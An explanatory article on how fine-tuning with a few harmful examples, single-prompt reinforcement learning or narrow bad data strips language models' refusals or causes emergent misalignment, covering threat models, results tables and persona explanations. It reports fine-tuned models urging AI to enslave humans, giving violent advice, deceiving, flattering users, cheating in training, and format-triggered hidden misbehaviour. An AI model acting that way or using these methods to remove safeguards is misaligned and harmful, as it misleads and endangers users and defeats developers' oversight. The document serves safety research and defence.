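# How fine-tuning on small or malicious datasets erodes the safety behaviour of language models, and the defences against it

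## Fine-tuning, safety training and who controls what

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller dataset. Companies use it to fit a general model to one job, such as sorting customer complaints or writing in a house style. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces. This can have effects the customer didn't want, including weakening the model's safety behaviour, which is how its developer trained it to respond to harmful or unethical requests, chiefly by refusing them or answering without the harmful part. A model that refused to help with a scam before fine-tuning may help with one afterwards. Researchers have seen this happen after training on a handful of harmful examples and, to a lesser degree, after training on harmless data.

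Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, group harmful fine-tuning with jailbreaks, as attacks that use data to make a model misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning alters them and so affects every later conversation with that copy of the model.

### Where refusals come from

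The first stage is pre-training, in which a developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, and it has also learned from whatever harmful material the text contained.

The developer then trains the model on examples of requests with good answers, and usually also on pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked one as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model to predict these preferences, and trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without the second model. The result is an instruction-tuned model.

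Developers also train safety behaviour at this stage, in the same way. They mix safety examples in with the ordinary ones, each pairing a harmful request with the safe answer the model should give. A refusal is therefore like any other answer that training has made likely. Providers often run separate filters around a model as well, but the model's own refusals depend on the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic, and further training can change all of them.

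Models vary greatly in how much safety training they have had. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) started from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with no safety training and gave it their own, using 1,000 examples repeated 50 times. Using their own examples let them track how well the model still fitted those examples later. But they note that commercial services typically use far more alignment data. A defence that protects a model with so little safety training may work better or worse on one that a company spent months making safe.

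### What one training step does

Supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, uses pairs of a prompt x and a target answer y. Write y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer and θ for the weights. The training program computes a loss:

L(θ) = − log p_θ(y | x) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is the negative log-probability of the target answer given the prompt. It is zero if the model was certain to produce that answer, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. A token the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, while a token it gave a probability of one in a thousand adds about 6.9.

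A gradient step then works out, for every weight that may change, in which direction a small change would lower the loss, and moves all of them a little that way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Each training step makes the target answer somewhat more probable the next time the prompt comes up. The push is strongest for the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. For each target token, the push on the model's internal score is one minus the probability the token already had, so a token at 90% gets a push of 0.1 and a token at 1% gets 0.99. If the prompt is a dangerous request and the target answer complies, a model that reliably refuses gives the opening of that answer a very low probability, so the first steps push hard toward compliance.

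The fine-tuning loss scores only the target answers, so it does not reward the model for continuing to refuse requests that are not in the dataset. Refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning only to the extent that the updates happen not to change them. Many defences in effect add a term to the loss that rewards preserving refusals.

The learning rate η sets how far each step moves the weights. A batch is the group of examples whose losses the program averages before each step, and an epoch is one complete pass through the dataset. With 500 examples and batches of ten, an epoch is 50 steps.

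Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. It adds the product BA to a large weight matrix W, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million weights, a LoRA of rank 8 trains about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training so few numbers does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. LoRA needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, and a provider can keep one copy of the base model and a small add-on for each customer. Google Cloud recommends parameter-efficient tuning, which includes LoRA, for its lower cost and smaller data needs, and full fine-tuning for highly complex tasks.

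To measure that change, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same options:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

The KL divergence from a probability distribution P to another, Q, is zero when the two are identical and grows as Q assigns less probability to outcomes that are likely under P. Suppose the original model begins its reply to a request with a refusal 90% of the time and with compliance 10% of the time, and the fine-tuned model does each half the time. The divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one is then about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives a different number. RLHF commonly includes a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point, and some defences use a similar penalty.

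Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement fine-tuning has no target answers. In Google Cloud's version, the model produces several responses to each prompt, a scoring function grades them between −1 and 1, and training adjusts a LoRA adapter to raise the grade. Most research on how fine-tuning weakens refusals concerns supervised fine-tuning.

### Three kinds of data

Nearly every customer means to upload a small, harmless dataset, such as support tickets, labelled reviews or product descriptions. Training on this kind of data is called benign fine-tuning. These datasets are far smaller than those used in pre-training. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, and Microsoft suggests 50 to 100 for a first test and 500 or more for a model in production.

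A small malicious dataset contains only harmful requests with full answers. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), summarises experiments in which ten such examples were enough to erode a model's safety behaviour.

A third kind of dataset mixes malicious examples into harmless ones. Its poison ratio is the share of harmful examples, so a set of 1,000 with a ratio of 5% contains 50. The mixture is harder to spot than a purely malicious set, and the model still learns the customer's task, so testing only that task won't reveal the problem. Huang and colleagues classify all three kinds by their poison ratio, p, where p = 0 is benign fine-tuning and anything higher is harmful fine-tuning.

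The scale is convenient, but it does not capture the author's purpose, which is worth distinguishing from the text's content. The Stanford HAI brief also describes training examples that had no explicitly harmful content, that moderation tools did not flag, and that were written to make the model more obliging. A set of such examples has p = 0 even though it is intended as an attack, so a defender who can only count harmful examples will misclassify it.

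A customer with no harmful purpose may still upload harmful examples, for instance by scraping a forum or exporting chat logs without reading them. Huang and colleagues think this is more common than deliberate attack. They stress an unusual motive for deliberate attackers, who may want to frame the provider because it may be liable for harmful answers that come from its own servers. Wanting the harmful answers seems a sufficient motive without this.

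### Two ways to score the damage

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils. If a fine-tuned model complies with 30 of 100, its ASR is 30%. The judge of whether a response complies may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions. An ASR means little without the name of the judge, because different judges can give the same responses different scores and some are easy to fool.

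The harmfulness score grades each answer from 1, for a refusal or other harmless answer, to 5, for full compliance with the harmful request. The judge is usually a strong language model with a rubric. Researchers report either the average score or the share of answers that scored 5, which is an ASR with a strict judge. The average can hide differences in how models behave. A model that refuses half the requests and fully answers the rest averages 3, and so does one that gives a vague, half-useful reply to every request, though few people would call them equally dangerous.

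Huang and colleagues' "harmful score" comes from a classifier that labels each output harmful or not, so despite its name it is a measure like the attack success rate (ASR), not the 1-to-5 scale. They also report accuracy on the customer's task, because a defence that preserves refusals by preventing the model from learning anything is useless to the customer.

### Who can do what

Research on defences assumes one of two settings. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads data, and the provider trains the model and serves it without releasing the weights. In the open-weight setting, anyone can download the model and retrain it.

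| | Hosted fine-tuning | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Customer supplies them; provider can inspect, filter or add to them | User decides |
| Training method | Provider decides | User decides |
| Settings such as epochs | Provider decides, in most threat models | User decides |
| Model after training | Provider can test, repair or withdraw it | User holds it |
| When the developer can act | Before, during and after fine-tuning | Before release |

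For the hosted setting, Huang and colleagues assume that the defender has one dataset of safety examples and another of harmful requests with harmful answers. They sensibly require that the second dataset not overlap with the attacker's data, since testing a defence on the same examples it was tuned on would not show that it works against new ones. Someone has to write or collect both datasets, and the number of examples needed varies widely between methods.

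Huang and colleagues give two reasons why a provider doesn't simply repeat the safety training after every fine-tuning job. Running the full alignment data again for each customer takes too much computing, and it may undo part of what the customer paid for. Checks take less computing. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from the time of GPT-4o, describes steps to detect harmful content in both the training data and the finished model's outputs.

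Huang and colleagues assume in their threat model that customers have no say over the training settings, but Google Cloud lets them choose the number of epochs, the size of the LoRA adapter and a multiplier on the learning rate. A provider that has tested a defence only at its default settings therefore does not know how well the defence works at the settings a customer picks.

Anyone who retrains an open-weight model can switch off any safeguard that works during or after training. The developer's only chance of stopping an attacker is to release weights that are hard to retrain for harm. A well-meaning user, such as a hospital fine-tuning a downloaded model on its own records, can apply all the defences that a hosted fine-tuning service could, if it knows that it should and has the safety examples to do it.

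### Hosted fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which many of the early attack experiments used. It opened self-serve fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and by its count thousands of organisations have since trained hundreds of thousands of models through the service. According to OpenAI's published timetable, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is due on 14 January 2027.

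The timetable does not explain the shutdown. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that fewer customers need fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions much better and prompting has become cheaper and faster. This reason is commercial, and OpenAI has not named safety as a motive, so attributing the decision to safety would be guesswork.

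Other large providers still offer fine-tuning. Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Microsoft's *AI on Azure* still listed fine-tuning among the company's services at the end of October. Microsoft also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models. Under a schedule it published around the middle of the year, existing customers can keep fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027, about three months after OpenAI itself stops offering this.

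Amazon's fine-tuning offer leans towards open-weight models. In mid-2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's Nova models, seven of Meta's Llama models and one Anthropic model, the two-year-old Claude 3 Haiku. In March, a separate service, Amazon SageMaker AI, added twelve open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). When a provider hosts the training of an open-weight model, anyone it turns away can download the same weights and train them elsewhere, so its checks bind only the customers who choose to stay.

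Some companies fall between the two settings. With Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, customers write their own training program, run it on the company's machines and own the resulting model. Together AI could in principle inspect the data, but it does not choose the training method, so the customer decides whether to use any defence that changes the training process.

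## What a few harmful examples do to refusals

Much of this research goes back to an experiment that Qi, Zeng and colleagues published in October 2023 as *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They paired harmful requests with answers that complied, then fine-tuned two models on 10, 50 or 100 of these pairs, with five passes over the data in each run. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with seven billion parameters.

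The test used 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and caused nearly all of the increase in harmful answers. Training on 100 examples instead raised the rate of harmful answers by another three percentage points, or about ten of the 330 requests. Llama 2 was somewhat more resistant at first and needed 50 examples to reach 80%. After ten examples, its answers had an average grade of 3.58. Half of them scored 5, so the rest must have averaged about 2.2, which means that some were neither refusals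 nor full compliance.

Llama was fine-tuned on ten examples in batches of ten, so five epochs came to five gradient steps. Those steps raised the number of requests it fully complied with from one to 165 out of 330. Safety training, by contrast, uses at least thousands of examples. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that safety training makes only fairly superficial changes to a model.

None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had not just memorised a few forbidden answers. Ten examples could hardly have included one from each of the 11 test categories. When Qi and colleagues broke down GPT-3.5's results after training on 100 examples, the harmfulness grades had risen in all 11. The model most likely learned something the examples had in common, roughly that it should comply with harmful requests, and applied this to requests it had never seen.

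Qi and colleagues began every conversation with an instruction that urged the model to obey. The original models received the same instruction and still refused nearly everything, so the instruction alone can't explain the change.

*Shadow Alignment* (2023) reported a similar loss of refusals after training on 100 examples. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 using LoRA, which keeps the original weights frozen. Neither the frozen weights nor the tenfold increase in size protected the model. Zhan and colleagues (2024) undid GPT-4's safety training through a fine-tuning service.

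### Newer models and mixed data

Small open-weight models from the following years are no more resistant to this. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on 100 harmful examples, both alone and mixed into the data for three ordinary tasks: writing database queries, solving school maths problems and summarising conversations. The table shows attack success rates, as judged by a classifier from HarmBench, a public set of safety tests.

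| Model | Before | Harmful examples alone | Mixed with database queries | Mixed with maths | Mixed with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 93.6% | 99.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 96.4% | 99.1% |

After fine-tuning, the three models fulfilled similar shares of the requests, although their initial rates had differed widely. Mistral 7B already fulfilled nearly a quarter of the requests before fine-tuning, so it had less safety behaviour to lose.

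Adding ordinary data did almost nothing to weaken the effect of the harmful examples. Llama 3.1 solved 84.7% of the maths problems after training on the mixture and 84.9% after training on maths alone, so a maths test would not have revealed the damage to its refusals. Providers also can't count on finding the harmful examples in the upload, because attackers can disguise them from filters.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model from the 2023 experiment. After training on a hundred examples, it gave harmful answers 95.2% of the time, compared with the 80.0% that Qi and colleagues measured. Zhang and colleagues used a classifier that only decides whether an answer is harmful, so they may have counted some answers that GPT-4, the judge in the earlier study, would have graded 4. The training data and settings also differed. Since the two results for the same model are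 15 points apart, there is good reason not to read much into smaller gaps between studies.

Some experiments have found that safety erodes much more gradually as harmful examples are added. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports a harmful score of 2.2% after ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 maths problems. The score was 16.2% when 100 of the 1,000 examples were harmful, 57.3% with 300 and 71.3% with 500. Zhang and colleagues had also mixed 100 harmful examples with problems from the same maths collection, but got 93.6% on a closely related model.

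It isn't clear why the results differ so much. The size of the dataset, the training settings, the starting model and the scoring could all contribute. Neither the number of harmful examples nor the poison ratio determines the outcome by itself. A defence that works at a poison ratio of 10% may have stopped a strong attack or a weak one, and the only way to tell is to check how much undefended fine-tuning weakened safety in the same experiment.

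### How few examples are enough

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained LoRA adapters for six open-weight models, with between 7 and 14 billion weights, on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They repeated each run three times with different random choices, including which examples to use.

After fine-tuning on five harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused 5% or less of harmful requests, down from at least 92%. Yi-1.5-9B refused between 5% and 13% after ten examples, and Qwen 2.5 14B refused at most 2% after 25. In one set of runs, neither five nor ten examples broke OLMo-2-13B's refusals, but in another, ten did. After 100 examples, none of the six models refused more than 6% of requests.

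Tulu 3 8B started from the same pre-trained model as Llama 3.1 8B but received different training afterwards. It withstood ten harmful examples but not 25, so the training that follows pre-training seems to affect how quickly a model loses its refusals. The gain was a couple of dozen examples at most, which would not stop an attacker but might help a customer who uploads a few bad examples by accident.

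These figures are refusal rates, and a model that no longer refuses may still not help with the harmful request. Lee and colleagues searched the beginning of each answer for stock refusal phrases and also had Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, label the answer safe or unsafe. The two methods disagreed on about 10% of the roughly 91,000 answers from all their experiments, nearly always because an answer contained no refusal phrase but was harmless. The distinction hardly matters after fine-tuning on 100 examples, since Llama Guard labelled between 84% and 98% of those answers unsafe. It could matter more after five examples, for which Lee and colleagues give only the refusal rate.

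A model that rarely refuses harmful requests can still fulfil few of them. Lee and colleagues left Mistral 7B out of their analysis because, before any harmful training, it explicitly refused only 16% to 18% of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found that the same version fulfilled only 23.6%. The two teams used different test requests, which may explain part of the gap, but the model probably also gave many replies that were neither refusals nor harmful.

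### Larger models

Somewhat weak evidence suggests that larger models are easier to corrupt than smaller ones, even though they are better at most things.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. In the experiment on refusals, each dataset had 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them harmful and the rest passages from books. In most families the larger models picked up the harmful behaviour faster, with Google's Gemma 2 the likely exception. The general trend is perhaps unsurprising, since larger models tend to need fewer examples to learn anything.

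The scores come from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with its own automatic judge, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 and gives more credit to specific, convincing answers. Larger models usually write better answers, so some of their higher scores may reflect skill rather than a greater willingness to comply. The trend therefore doesn't show that larger models have weaker refusals, though it still matters for misuse because a competent harmful answer is worse than a clumsy one.

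Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, used the same kind of score on more recent models. They attacked 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion weights in nine ways, searching over training settings each time. They counted only runs in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. For every model, at least one attack took it above 0.74. Without this limit, some runs produced models that complied with harmful requests but were nearly useless. Qwen3 8B, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test.

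Hossain and colleagues then trained two larger models on 64 harmful examples each. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3 8B. Under a second type of attack, the two Qwen models were almost level, at 0.88 for the larger and 0.89 for the smaller. They call these experiments preliminary, and two models are too few to establish a trend, but the results show that having 70 billion weights doesn't make a model safe. Neither study compared models larger than 72 billion weights, and the leading commercial models of 2026 are probably much larger.

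### Reinforcement learning and the single prompt

All the experiments described so far required someone to supply harmful answers, but reinforcement fine-tuning needs only requests and a way to score the model's answers.

*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same 4,000 harmful requests and about the same amount of computing for each. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 6% of requests from StrongREJECT. The most damaging supervised run raised this to 68%, and reinforcement learning to 79%.

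The two methods differed more in their effect on the model's skills. That supervised run cut its accuracy on school maths from 89% to 49%, while reinforcement learning left it at 89%. Feng and colleagues also gave the models difficult questions on dangerous subjects, reworded to make the malicious purpose plain. The best supervised model got 52% right, and the model trained with reinforcement learning got 65%. A plausible reason is that supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate the answers in the dataset, which may be worse than its own, whereas reinforcement learning picks out the most harmful of the answers the model already writes.

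That experiment used 4,000 requests, so it is weak evidence about small datasets. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained on a single harmful request with no answer attached, rewarding the model for complying. This weakened the safety behaviour of 15 models with between 7 and 20 billion weights. The share of requests that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b fulfilled in a test called Sorry-Bench rose from 13% to 93%. The training request was fairly mild, but compliance rose broadly across the test's 44 categories of harm, and the model's scores on tests of general ability changed little.

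The result varied widely between tests. The same model's share of harmful answers rose from almost zero to 96% on HarmBench, but only to 46% on StrongREJECT. In its account of the research, Microsoft (2026), where Russinovich and colleagues work, advises teams to run safety tests alongside the usual tests of ability whenever they adapt a model.

Training on one prompt with reinforcement learning differs from training on one example with supervised fine-tuning, because the model wrote many answers to the prompt and a second model scored each one. Most of the information about how to behave came from those scores, so the result is less surprising than "one example" suggests. A provider that checks a customer's upload for harmful examples could therefore find only a single mild request and overlook the scoring criteria, which matter more.

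## How narrow bad data spread to conduct beyond refusal

Fine-tuning on harmful examples weakens a model's refusals, but fine-tuning on other bad answers, such as faulty code or wrong medical advice, can make the model behave badly when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Betley, Tan and colleagues described this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and the paper's title is now the usual name for broad bad behaviour that follows training on narrow bad data.

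According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with a security hole and not warning the user. They then asked eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly or what to do when bored. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and again for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for values and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish.

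Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on coding tasks, gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers proposed that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice. The rate of bad answers rose to 65% when the questions were formatted like the coding tasks.

Two control datasets help show what caused the broad misalignment. The first had secure code for the same tasks. The second had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned. Since the second dataset contained identical insecure code, the code alone can't be responsible. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code implies a malicious author when it secretly leaves its user vulnerable, but not when a teacher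 requested it.

The second control can still produce some misaligned answers, though. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated it with GPT-4.1 and added a note about educational purposes to the test questions. The model then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

A version of the original study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to the publisher's press release, it was still unclear how the behaviour spreads between tasks (Nature Asia, 2026).

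### Bad conduct from a model that still refuses

A model that has lost its refusals does what a malicious user wants. An emergently misaligned model may suggest something harmful to a user who only said they were bored, but still refuse a direct request for something dangerous. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) draws this distinction in its review of earlier research. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. The model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but its responses to the harmful requests in StrongREJECT changed little.

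A provider that tests only refusals could miss damage to other conduct, although the two can occur together. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of conduct with 3,202 test items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice will naturally give more of it. The average refusal rate changed by at most about six percentage points for any model, but some models produced much more dangerous content.

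They express each change as a share of the room a model had left to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceived in 50% of its answers before training and 70% afterwards would score 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The table gives this score for four of the eight kinds of conduct and for the average of all eight.

| Model | All eight | Deception | Discrimination | Dangerous content | Sycophancy |
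|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

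Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. The other four kinds of conduct were abusive language, hostility to humanity, invented facts, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Help with weapons changed least, by at most 0.18.

Deception rose substantially in seven of the eight models. Before fine-tuning, 46% to 70% of answers already counted as deceptive, so the measure probably includes some ordinary error or role-play. Ministral's figures also need caution, because the model lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability. Qwen3.8's near-zero result may be due to Domingues and colleagues' use of LoRA adapters, which left an important part of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

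Matched control models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning itself can explain the increases. But each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

The benchmark covers much more than the original eight questions, but it has no category for privacy or for seeking control. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports both in models trained on insecure code. The benchmark also doesn't test long conversations or the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The most important gap may be agentic tasks, where a model takes actions as well as answering. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on models that had learned to cheat in training. Further safety training removed the bad conduct from chat-like tests, but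 up to 70% of it remained in agentic ones.

### Replications, and how far to trust the rates

Other teams soon reproduced the effect with different data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. All eight datasets made it broadly misaligned, and more so than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch by skimming the data. Wang and colleagues also summarise results from Turner and colleagues (2025), who got 40% misaligned answers from a model with 14 billion weights, while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

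The data need not have an obvious meaning. In a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, given for the research organisation FAR.AI, one of the original researchers described training a model on number sequences that included some numbers with bad associations. The model gave misaligned answers when the test questions were formatted similarly to the training data.

The effect is well established, but the percentages are much less reliable. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judges and slightly different cut-off rules, the misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two odd but harmless datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic tastes and one of toilet humour, and classed 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers as misaligned, respectively. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that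 a model learned anything malicious from its training data.

A dataset can score zero on the original eight questions and still change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Insecure code, the dataset that began this line of research, averaged 0.00 on those questions across the eight models Domingues and colleagues tested. On their longer test, the same fine-tuned models had shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. Misaligned maths data also scored 0.00 on the eight questions but raised deception by 0.31.

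### A persona or an erosion

The two main explanations for why the damage spreads are that the model becomes more like a bad character it learned about in pre-training, or that it only loses the good conduct that later training gave it.

Wang and colleagues looked for the bad character in GPT-4o's activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many components, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million components, they picked the thousand whose activity had risen most after training on bad data. To test whether any of these controlled the model's conduct, they steered the model, which means adding a component to the activations, or subtracting it, as the model writes.

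The strongest component, labelled the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model could make the wrong answers in its training data more probable in two ways. It could learn a narrow rule, such as giving bad advice about cars, or it could become more like a character who gives bad advice about everything. The second change may be easier if the model already learned that character in pre-training.

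Later work has strengthened this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered four open-weight models in the same way. Steering a single component produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these components and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared persona directions with random ones. It extracted the persona directions before any bad training, which answers the objection that a component found in a misaligned model might be a product of the misalignment.

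Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code erodes a model's existing alignment. The paper compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pre-trained model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after training on insecure code (the insecure-code model). The pre-trained and insecure-code models assigned similar probabilities to a malicious answer from the original study, while the instruction-tuned model assigned it a much lower one. Giordani then took the average difference between the activations of the pre-trained and instruction-tuned models as the direction in which instruction tuning had moved the model. Along this direction, the insecure-code model resembled the instruction-tuned model in the early layers but drifted back towards the pre-trained model in the deeper layers.

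Giordani also offers a reason why damage in one area would spread to others. The changes that instruction tuning made to the model's handling of insecure code overlapped with those for toxic conversation. If one internal mechanism restrains both, weakening it for code would also weaken it for conversation.

These results are consistent with erosion, but they are correlations. Giordani measured the drift on insecure code, the same data the third model was trained on, so some of the drift may only reflect the model learning its task. Giordani doesn't claim that comparing the training signals proves the cause.

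In the most direct test of whether emergent misalignment is only the loss of safety training, Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never received that training. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, even though it should have had little to lose. This rules out the simplest form of the erosion account but not a broader one, because the model had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and losing that might also let bad conduct through.

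The persona account seems better supported, mainly because when researchers changed the proposed cause, the conduct changed with it. But the two accounts overlap, since Vetter and colleagues found that training on bad data both amplified components linked to deception and manipulation and suppressed those linked to safety and to being an assistant. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because each explanation rests on different models, data and training methods.

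### How many bad examples it takes

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals. Emergent misalignment has usually required far more data, although nobody seems to have established a minimum.

Wang and colleagues kept their datasets at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples, or 1,500, were bad. With insecure code it took 75%, or 4,500. The toxic persona component was more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero, so it might serve as an early warning.

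The rest of the dataset also matters. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which resemble the test questions more than secure code does. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a similar result. When training included chat data, only one of six models showed clear misalignment, at 18%.

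But much of this apparent protection disappeared when Dubiński and colleagues asked for answers in a format that resembled code. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time if a fifth of its training data had been insecure code, and 25.0% if nine tenths had. The model had learned to behave badly in contexts that resembled code, so ordinary questions did not trigger the behaviour. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model answered general questions properly, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

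Such a trigger can work with quite few examples. Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. The model gave misaligned answers 11% of the time when a question asked for that format.

### Reversing it with good examples

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on good answers. After 35 steps on secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. They count this as 120 examples, although 35 batches of four make 140. Elsewhere they give 200 examples for full suppression of the misalignment, and "a few hundred" in the abstract.

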